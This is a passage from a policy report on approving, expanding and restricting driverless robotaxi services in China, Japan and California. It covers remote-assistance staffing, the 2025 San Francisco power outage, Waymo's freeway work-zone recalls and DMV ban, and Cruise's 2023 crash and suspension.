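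2. **Demonstration.** The company may carry passengers or goods to try out a service. It must first have tested for at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers in the area it wants to use, without a traffic offense or a crash for which it was responsible.
3. **Commercial operation.** The city may allow fares and let the company move its safety staff out of the driver's seat, and eventually out of the car.

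The demonstration stage requires about 620 miles of driving, compared with California's 50,000, which is too few to show much about the crash rate. But the company must cover that distance in the area where it will operate, and cities can add their own conditions. Guidance issued by China's Ministry of Transport in 2023 allows remote supervision of robotaxis if the city agrees, with at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, whereas California sets no minimum ratio. The Chinese requirement limits how much a company can save by removing the safety driver.

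City permits allowed Baidu to begin charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing when no national law gave it a general right to do so. The permits are local, so Baidu must still apply to operate in another city, though a good record in Wuhan can support its application.

Automated cars for the general market need national approval, which has been slower. In November 2023, four Chinese ministries announced a pilot program for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, in which carmakers apply jointly with the companies that will operate the cars. The ministries selected nine groups in June 2024, and the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. A Changan sedan may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox sedan may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. At first, only designated companies could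 operate them. The two carmakers waited two years for permission to use a few roads, although the small scale also limited the harm from any mistake.

China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's next national rules build on the draft UN regulation but add more detailed provisions. If those provisions include fixed tests, manufacturers will know more precisely what they have to pass, but they may need separate evidence for China.

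In China, responsibility for a crash depends partly on the city. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, the driver is liable if a car with a driver on board is at fault, and the owner or manager is liable if there is no driver. Either can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

### Japan

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. A company needs approval of the vehicle and a permit for the way it will operate:

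1. The transport ministry examines the vehicle and sets the conditions in which its ADS may drive.
2. The company applies to the public safety commission of the prefecture, the body that oversees the local police. It submits a plan covering the route, the staff, and what they will do if the vehicle stops or crashes.
3. The commission consults the local mayor and decides whether the service can run safely without seriously obstructing traffic. It must also find that the service would benefit local residents.
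4. To charge fares, the company needs the usual license for a passenger transport business.

The company must appoint a supervisor, on board or remote, who responds when the ADS cannot continue. After a crash, it must also send someone to the scene if nobody is on board. Japanese law holds whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit, normally the company, liable for deaths and injuries. To avoid liability, the company must prove that it was not at fault, that the victim or someone else was, and that the vehicle had no defect.

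The first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, where small electric carts carry passengers along about two kilometers of a former railway line at up to 12 km/h. The ministry approved the vehicle in March 2023, the commission granted the permit on May 11, and the service opened ten days later. The procedure suited this project because the carts had already run there for years at lower levels of automation and the route was closed to ordinary cars.

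Japan first used its Level 4 approval procedure for slow carts. A citywide robotaxi service would require officials to assess far more junctions and types of traffic. In 2024, the government set out to cut approval times from about 11 months to two, which suggests that it thought its reviews were slowing deployment. Waymo's plans for Japan will test whether the procedure can handle a large service.

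### The five procedures compared

The EU row in the table covers approval of the vehicle, while the German row includes the national decisions on its use.

| Regime | Who approves | Main evidence | Limits on area and fleet | Who answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | National approval authority for the vehicle; member states for its use | Safety concept, management audit, scenario tests and credible simulations | Predefined areas or routes; 1,500 registrations per type per year, except for valet parking | The manufacturer for the safety of the ADS; national law decides who compensates victims |
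| Germany | Federal Motor Transport Authority for the vehicle; usually a state or local authority for the area | Proof of technical capability, safety concept and suitability of the roads | Approved operating area; no separate national limit on fleet size | The keeper and its insurer, who can claim against the manufacturer |
| Britain | Transport secretary, with local consent for taxi-like pilots | For full authorization, safety at the level of a careful and competent driver | Passenger permits name the area and vehicles and last up to five years | For authorized vehicles, the insurer, who can claim against the manufacturer |
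| China | City authorities for services; national ministries for models sold on the ordinary market | Closed-site tests, local road tests and a clean record in the area | Cities set areas and vehicle numbers; national Level 3 approvals name roads and top speeds | Depends on the city; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager if there is no driver |
| Japan | Transport ministry for the vehicle; prefectural public safety commission for the service | Vehicle examination, operating plan and benefit to residents | Route or area and vehicles in the approved plan | Normally the operating company, for deaths and injuries |

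## Adding roads, cities, weather and vehicles

An approval covers the vehicle, roads and service that the company described in its application. Most companies want to change one of these soon after launch, and each change calls for a shorter version of the work that led to the first driverless trip:

1. The company describes the new conditions in the same terms as its ODD, such as road types, speeds, weather and local traffic laws.
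2. It compares them with the conditions in which its vehicles already drive and lists the differences.
3. It tests those differences in simulation, on a track and on the new roads with safety drivers.
4. It launches with restrictions, for example with few cars or with only employees as passengers.
5. It lifts the restrictions one at a time as results come in.

The comparison in step 2 saves the most work but carries the most risk. A company that already drives in San Francisco doesn't have to start again with traffic lights in San Diego, but it can only test differences its engineers have noticed.

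### San Diego in sixteen weeks

Waymo's 2026 launch in San Diego shows how a company lifts restrictions in a new city.

| Date in 2026 | Step in San Diego |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Waymo announces that it will take human supervisors out of its cars |
| August 14 | Waymo says it has state approval to offer rides |
| September 2 | Waymo begins admitting people who signed up |
| October 14 | Anyone can order a ride |
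| October 27 | Waymo announces an extension north through Clairemont and University City to La Jolla |

Waymo took its first public riders eight weeks after the July announcement and limited who could ride for another six weeks. It enlarged the service area only after opening the service to everyone, so it expanded rider access and the area separately. The dates come from Holt's *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026), CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026), Compton, Waymo (2026) and Lambert.

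San Antonio took much longer. Waymo announced driverless operation there and in four other cities in November 2025, and said that removing the driver had become routine (*Safe, Routine, Ready*, 2025). It began carrying the public in San Antonio in February 2026 but did not open the service to everyone until October 14, the same day as in San Diego. Waymo's announcements don't explain the difference. Its experience elsewhere in California may have helped in San Diego, or a shortage of cars may have prolonged the waiting list in San Antonio.

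On October 14, Waymo also began serving San Antonio's international airport. Airports have crowded curbs, sudden stops and their own pickup rules, and the airport authority usually issues a separate permit. In the Bay Area, Waymo began serving San José's airport at the same time as it introduced freeway rides, which it offered first to selected riders, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

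### The scale of Waymo's expansion

In February 2026, Waymo added four markets, bringing its total to ten. Its cars were making more than 400,000 trips a week, and the company aimed for a million paid trips a week by the end of the year, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major US markets* (2026). Shortly before that summer's soccer World Cup, Waymo announced expansions that would bring its service area to over 1,400 square miles in 11 cities. By September it served 14 cities.

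The nearly 250 square miles announced in late October equal about 18 percent of that earlier total. In Los Angeles, the service extended down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance. In Nashville, it reached south to the zoo, and in Orlando, coverage on the east side nearly doubled. The rest was in San Diego and the Bay Area. Most of the additions border districts that Waymo already served, so the list of differences was probably short, but all five areas draw on the same remote staff.

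### Which evidence transfers

The California Public Utilities Commission asked companies whether some changes to an ODD, such as adding freeways, should require a new attestation of 30 days' driving. Waymo (2026) replied that this makes sense for newcomers, but that companies already carrying passengers have the necessary road experience. This argument is convincing for another district of San Francisco but much less so for freeways. The table shows roughly what a company can reuse.

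| Change | Evidence that mostly transfers | Evidence the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Another district | Driving skills, reliability of the hardware | Map, unusual junctions, schools, fire stations |
| Another city | Driving skills, tests of the vehicle | Traffic laws, local habits, procedures with first responders |
| Airport | Slow driving among pedestrians | Pickup rules, crowded curbs, places to wait |
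| Freeway | Reliability of the hardware | Long-range detection, merging, safe stops at high speed |
| Snow | Maps, traffic laws | Grip, hidden lane markings, blocked sensors |
| New vehicle | Maps, traffic laws, test scenarios | Sensor views, braking, steering, behavior after a fault |
| More cars | How one car drives | Remote staffing, depots, events that affect many cars |

A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, partly because freeway speeds are higher. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 22 meters to stop from 30 miles per hour. From 65 miles per hour it needs about 85 meters, so it has to recognize a mattress in its lane from almost four times as far away. A crash at the higher speed also involves 4.7 times as much kinetic energy.

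Freeways also have different hazards. They don't have intersections, where Waymo has a large advantage over human drivers, and its advantage in rear-end crashes, which do happen on freeways, is only half as large. A faulty car can usually stop in a city lane without much danger, but a car stopped on a freeway may cause a crash. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo described a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. By then, the company had used it only in training.

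When a service expands to a new city, even a similar one, the evidence that its crash rate is low there is indirect at first. Waymo (2026) publishes results for only five metropolitan areas, so most of the cities it now serves have no published results of their own. The existing results are reasonable evidence for ordinary streets in San Diego, because those streets resemble the ones in Los Angeles.

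Engineers can make a car slide on a test track at any time of year, but they can only see how other drivers behave around plowed snow in winter. A company that starts service in a cold city in September therefore needs evidence from an earlier winter or a similar city. Without it, the company must stop the service when snow falls.

### Measuring coverage of the ODD

Cars can drive many miles and still have barely driven in some conditions. For example, suppose an ODD has four types of road, three kinds of weather, two kinds of light and three levels of traffic, which makes 72 combinations. Adding snow as a fourth kind of weather creates 24 more. Even a large number of miles in Phoenix would not cover these, because it almost never snows there.

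Engineers who can't test every combination thoroughly may instead test every pair of conditions. Adding snow creates nine new pairs: four with types of road, two with light and three with traffic. Four well-chosen drives can include all nine. But four drives are too few to estimate the crash rate, and they may miss hazards that nobody listed, such as road salt on a camera lens.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes separate measures of whether recorded scenarios cover the whole ODD and whether they include all the relevant events in the driving data. The researchers extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from drone recordings of German highways. Coverage could reach 100 percent under certain conditions, and where it fell short, the measures showed what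 to add. A company could use the measures to plan its next tests, but 100 percent coverage would apply only to the categories it chose.

Waymo relies on detailed maps, but some developers want cars to detect lanes with their sensors as they drive, so that the cars can enter unmapped places. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual tests exaggerated how well models could do this. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset, over 80 percent of the validation and test samples were within 5 meters of a training sample, so a model could score well by memorizing the street. When the researchers separated the training and test locations, some models lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. Newer models may do better, but developers still need to test them on streets that were not in the training data.

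### How many remote assistants a fleet needs

Adding cars on familiar streets can leave a company short of remote staff, whom the cars share, even if each car drives as well as before. California doesn't require approval for a larger fleet, so the company has to set its own conditions for adding cars.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula, with which call centers plan their staffing. Let A be the average number of agents busy at once, which is requests per minute multiplied by minutes per request. With N agents on duty, the chance that a request has to wait is:

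C = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W), where W = (A^N/N!) · N/(N − A)

Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis on the road. Each sends three help requests an hour, and an agent takes one minute to handle each one. That makes 50 requests a minute, so A is 50. With 50 agents or fewer, the queue would keep growing.

| Agents on duty | Chance that a request has to wait | Average wait over all requests |
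|---|---|---|
| 52 | 70% | 21 seconds |
| 55 | 38% | 5 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | Under 1 second |
| 70 | 0.5% | Almost zero |

If cars request help independently, as the formula assumes, a larger fleet needs slightly fewer agents per car. With ten times as many cars, about 530 agents, rather than 600, would keep the chance of waiting at 12 percent.

Now suppose the power fails and all 1,000 cars request help at once. Seventy agents can answer 70 cars a minute, so the last car waits about 14 minutes. If each car reaches another dark signal after five minutes of driving and requests help again, the queue never clears, and the average wait settles at about eight minutes per signal. The company would need at least 167 agents to prevent this. But if the cars requested help at only one signal in four, 70 agents could keep up after clearing the initial queue. In this example, changing the software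 is much cheaper than hiring enough agents for the busiest hour of the year.

Goodall reaches a similar result for a future in which all American cars drive themselves. If each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But if all the cars on the road in Boston needed an operator at once, that city alone would need 147,000 operators.

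Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, calculated how many remote agents are needed when requests arrive in batches. In their main example, a single uncertain car sends several possible situations to several agents at once, and they note that disasters also produce large batches. They found remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car. Researchers are also working on which cars agents should help first. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a system that identifies the vehicles likely to need an operator and summarizes each one's situation. Such a system could get help sooner to a car that is blocking an ambulance, but it would not increase the number of agents.

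Outsiders can't complete this calculation for any real company. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty in February for 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent, but the company withheld the number of requests as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often staff help their cars.

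Cruise's figures from 2023 allow a rough comparison. The company had one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*, and its cars had a remote session every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo. If Waymo's cars also had a session every five miles, their 4 million miles a week would produce about 4,800 requests an hour, and 70 agents would have at most 53 seconds for each. The real workload is probably lighter, because Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A regulator could ask for the figures in confidence and check whether there would be enough agents during a power cut.

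Companies can also limit demand on remote staff by running fewer cars. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Aurora told him that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

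The timeline combines Waymo's filing with the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Signals begin to go dark, and Waymo's cars cope at first |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
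| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters leave for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports about autonomous vehicles |

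Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and each car made just under two on average. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96 percent of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo said its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

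Waymo's cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the cars could handle the junctions. The confirmation checks were safe enough for a small fleet, but hundreds of cars requesting them at once overloaded the staff. Testing one car at a dark signal would not have revealed this problem.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had received an earlier warning during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The company addressed that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

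The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a city transit vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The city thinks the true number of incidents was higher, because its staff put emergency work ahead of reporting. It also admits it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

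Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from cars about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the main cause, but they may not be enough after an earthquake. The December outage also disrupted cellular networks, and a car without a connection has to get out of the way on its own. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block roads in a disaster. Bryant Walker Smith, at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a company may have to free them in a certain order.

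Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue for the new rules to address. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies, test the plans with those agencies and update the plans as the service grows. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that regulators need to oversee remote assistance. The city has the stronger case, because Waymo kept using an early precaution until that precaution failed at a larger scale. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

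### Emergency scenes and school buses

Robotaxis also obstruct emergency crews on ordinary days. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin. When a robotaxi is in their way, San Francisco firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car, a firefighter may have to drive it away.

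Staff qualifications matter more to Waymo's remote assistance than distance, which some critics focus on. Only Waymo's American event response team handles collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 people can help with a blocked ambulance. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Signals from there take about 250 milliseconds to reach the car, compared with 150 from its American centers, but that difference is tiny compared with the minutes that cars and dispatchers waited in December.

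Stopped school buses are another serious test, because children may step out from behind them. By late November 2025, Austin's school district had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times that school year, including five times after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, later found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Markey's office cites this case as a reason to doubt companies' claims that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. This safeguard may work when a remote assistant suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist. It is weaker when the car requests help because its software can't interpret the scene. Before entering a new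 district, a company should therefore test how both its cars and its remote assistants handle school buses.

### Depots and charging

A growing fleet also needs places to park, clean and charge its cars. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis making 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The cars drove 564,650 kilometers a day, or 8.3 per trip, when they could not wait at the curb between rides, and less when they could.

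Driving that far would also use about 117 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, assuming the simulated fleet uses a third of a kilowatt-hour per mile. That requires nearly 5 megawatts of charging power on average and more at busy times. Land is another constraint. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) simulates 7,000 robotaxis in New York and accounts for the difficulty of finding a large charging site near the center of demand in Manhattan. With a more distant depot, cars drive farther without passengers each time they charge.

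The December outage cut power to some of Waymo's own sites as well as the traffic lights, while the company was calling its cars back. A second depot on another part of the grid would keep some chargers running. Each depot also needs enough space for cars that arrive early and cannot charge.

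## Restricting a service and letting it return

A company or regulator can reimpose a restriction much faster than the company got it lifted. During the December 2025 power failure, Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco service within an evening. Letting a service return takes longer because someone has to judge whether the company has fixed the fault or only made it less frequent.

### Who can order a restriction

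The table combines federal recall law with the California DMV's rules in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Measure | Who orders it | Finding needed | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The company | None | Minutes or hours |
| Recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA if the manufacturer refuses | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | The company has five working days to report a defect it has identified; a dispute with NHTSA can take months |
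| Limit on area, roads, speed, weather, hours or fleet | DMV | A broken rule or an unreasonable risk | Usually 30 days' notice for a deployment permit; at once for an imminent hazard |
| Suspension or revocation of a permit | DMV | The same, or false safety information | 30 days' notice for deployment and 15 for testing; at once for an imminent hazard |

The Public Utilities Commission can separately suspend a company's permission to carry passengers. Zoox's exemption allows NHTSA to order the company to stop its fleet.

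The company running the service usually learns of a fault first and can act on it fastest. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee decides on pauses in service, according to the recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. But the company loses fares during a pause, so it has a reason to wait for one more incident before pausing.

The DMV can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the company keeps operating until an investigation is complete. The department therefore doesn't have to wait for an injury or know the cause. After making this finding, it must act immediately on a testing permit, but it "may" act immediately on a deployment permit, which covers far more passengers.

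A company under an immediate order can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force meanwhile. If the DMV gives 30 days' notice instead, a company that asks within ten days gets its hearing before the order takes effect. The DMV reviews its own decision in both cases, with the director or an officer of the department presiding.

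### Recalls

A robotaxi company can fix a defect by sending new software to its own fleet, sometimes before the public hears of the defect, while the owner of an ordinary car has to take it to a dealer after a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a recall of Waymo software after cars passed stopped school buses. Its chronology begins with an event that Waymo's monitoring identified on September 22, 2025. The recall covered software from the August 20 release up to the November 5 release, and Waymo filed the report in December, when the newer software was already in use. The August starting date suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. California doesn't require a permit amendment for an update.

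A recall doesn't automatically take robotaxis out of service. Once a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect, it may not sell the affected vehicles or introduce them into interstate commerce until it fixes them, and it must file eight quarterly progress reports. The company may still have to restrict cars already in service. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Temporarily keeping the cars off those roads in heavy rain would protect passengers while engineers worked on the software.

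A recall is useful because it requires the company to describe the defect publicly and fix every affected vehicle. NHTSA does not test the fix before the cars return, so a completed recall is only weak evidence that the defect is gone. The DMV receives a copy of the defect report the day the company files it and can immediately suspend the affected vehicles while the recall remains open.

### Notices of noncompliance

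Before July 2026, California police officers who stopped a driverless car had nobody to ticket. They can now write a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the license plate, and confirms that the ADS was engaged. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to company staff at the scene. An officer who saw the violation but did not stop the car sends the notice to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

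The notice carries no fine. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a ticket of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He thought the consequences mattered more than whether the notice was a fine or just bookkeeping.

The main consequence is that the DMV can demand sensor data and video, then require the company to identify every similar incident, the software version involved and the planned fix. If the company fails to answer, the DMV can suspend its permit. These demands could achieve more than a fine, because an officer sees one car make a mistake, while the company can search its whole fleet's records for the same mistake. However, the number of notices is a poor measure of safety, because it also depends on how many officers are nearby and what they choose to write up.

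### Waymo on freeways

After nearly two years of driverless freeway trips with employees in Phoenix, Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has since had to stop them twice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Waymo cars enter closed freeway work zones in Phoenix six times |
| May | The same happens seven times in San Francisco, and Waymo halts freeway rides |
| June 12 | Waymo reports a defect affecting 3,871 vehicles |
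| Late July | Freeway rides return |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| November 17 | The order becomes public, and news reports say that Waymo has paused freeway rides in every market |

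The spring figures come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), and the number of recalled vehicles from NHTSA. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the cars had driven past ramp closure signs. According to NHTSA, as reported by Quartz (2026), the software sometimes failed to detect the signs and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better sign detection would correct only the first of these failures.

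Waymo said it would combine new software with new operating procedures. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described improvements to scene recognition and routing, and reported that freeway rides had resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles after a two-month halt. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) also dated the return to late July, but a public listing of the recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, gives June 25. The listing does not explain the difference, though Waymo may have sent cars back to freeways without public riders first.

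The November order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, quoted the DMV as saying the incursions had recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". Waymo says it voluntarily restricted its freeway service in May, and the DMV did not specify in its statement who imposed the earlier restriction. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on US 101 and no car had crashed. Potter reported that an officer on Interstate 280 had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

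Waymo's long trial with employees could show that its cars merge and keep their distance well, but it evidently did not show that they would stay off closed ramps. Waymo keeps its release targets private, so outsiders cannot tell how many closures the cars had handled before November 2025. The company then missed an early chance to stop when it kept operating on San Francisco's freeways after six incursions in Phoenix in April. Seven more followed in San Francisco in May.

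The July return was another gate, and this time Waymo knew which fault to test for. Its fix may have worked in part. At the spring rate of six or seven incursions a month, there would have been about 20 in the 14 weeks from late July to November 5. The DMV described one closure that three cars entered. That suggests an improvement if freeway mileage was similar and there were no other incursions, but neither the mileage nor the full count of incursions is public. Even a large improvement may not be enough where people work on foot beside fast traffic.

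A ban on driverless freeway trips fits the hazard fairly well. A ban on only night driving or known work zones would have been narrower, but crews can close a lane at any hour, and the fault was failing to recognize closures. Suspending the whole permit would also have stopped Waymo's trips on ordinary streets in California, where its record is strong. The ban also covers cars outside the June recall, such as the Ojai vans, which InsideEVs says use a newer ADS. Including them is a reasonable precaution until Waymo shows that the newer system does not share the fault. The ban fits the police incident less well, because officers also direct traffic on city streets.

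The California DMV's order does not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas, where Waymo also ran freeway rides, so passengers and road crews there depended on Waymo to extend the pause voluntarily. The San Francisco Business Times first reported the order six days after it was issued.

Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence without putting driverless cars near road crews. The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban. On November 30, Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) still described the cars as off the freeways, and experts were asking why the roads they had expected to be easiest were so hard.

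### Cruise after the October 2023 crash

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

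The next day, Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, the DMV and other agencies and played them a video. The DMV later said it had seen only the first impact and the stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. It also found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but the staff in the meetings had planned to rely on the video and did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

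The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, finding that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit the same day. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless operation across the country.

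In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how the software responds after a crash. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In 2024 Cruise paid penalties to the commission and NHTSA, and admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

Cruise tried to return in stages. It began with manual driving in Phoenix in April 2024, then resumed tests with safety drivers there and in Texas. In September it announced a small supervised program in two Silicon Valley cities. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had restarted a driverless service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. A summary by the California Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

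More test miles in the earlier stages of deployment would probably not have revealed the fault that led to Cruise's recall. Cruise estimated in the recall that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. The chance of seeing at least one such crash over that distance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, at the higher rate and 5 percent at the lower rate. Pulling over after a crash usually reduces danger, but engineers could have found the problem through analysis, by asking what the car should do when it has lost track of a person it may have hit.

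Halving the fleet in August reduced the number of cars that could cause harm but did not change how each car behaved after a crash. The October suspension also addressed regulators' inability to rely on the company's account. Cruise could correct the software within weeks, and if that had been the only problem, a ban on moving after a collision might have been enough. Restoring trust required different evidence, including complete records, an outside investigation and new managers. The DMV left Cruise's permit for tests with safety drivers in place, so the company could begin again under closer control. It set no fixed length for the suspension but told Cruise what it had to do before applying for reinstatement.

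### Triggers that do not punish reporting

An automatic rule, such as suspending a permit after five reported incursions, would depend on evidence held mostly by the companies. Because each report would bring a company closer to suspension, its staff would have a reason to classify incidents as minor, define them narrowly or wait for more data. Cruise's staff kept quiet about the dragging even without such a rule.

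California's power over recalled vehicles could discourage companies from reporting defects. In June 2026, the DMV could have used Waymo's defect report to take nearly its whole fleet off the state's streets. The next company with a similar fault might then have called it a routine bug and not reported it. The DMV has discretion in these cases, so it can avoid this by restricting vehicles only on the roads or in the conditions where the defect is dangerous.

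American pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Robotaxi regulators could offer companies similar protection with the same exclusions, but they would need to remain free to restrict a service after a fault is reported. Otherwise a company could repeatedly report the same fault and keep operating.

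The triggers in this table follow from the two cases and the San Francisco power failure. None depends on how many reports a company files, and outsiders such as police, road crews and emergency dispatchers can observe several of them.

| Trigger | First restriction | Evidence for return |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives into an active work zone | No driverless trips on that type of road, wherever the same software runs | The cause of every known case, and a record of closures handled correctly |
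| The same fault recurs after a fix | The regulator, not the company, decides when the service returns | An outside check of the fix, then a restart in one city |
| A car seriously injures someone and nobody can explain why | A safety driver in every car | Complete recordings, and tests of similar situations |
| Emergency crews cannot reach remote staff in time | Fewer cars | A drill at the busiest expected level of demand |
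| The company hides or misstates safety information | Suspension of driverless permits | Full records and an outside investigation |

The first trigger would have stopped Waymo's freeway rides in April 2026, before the incursions in San Francisco. It would also sometimes stop a service over a single unusual event, such as a closure that a human driver would have missed too. The company could resolve such a case within days by releasing the recording, which gives it another reason to be open about its incidents.

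### Evidence for return

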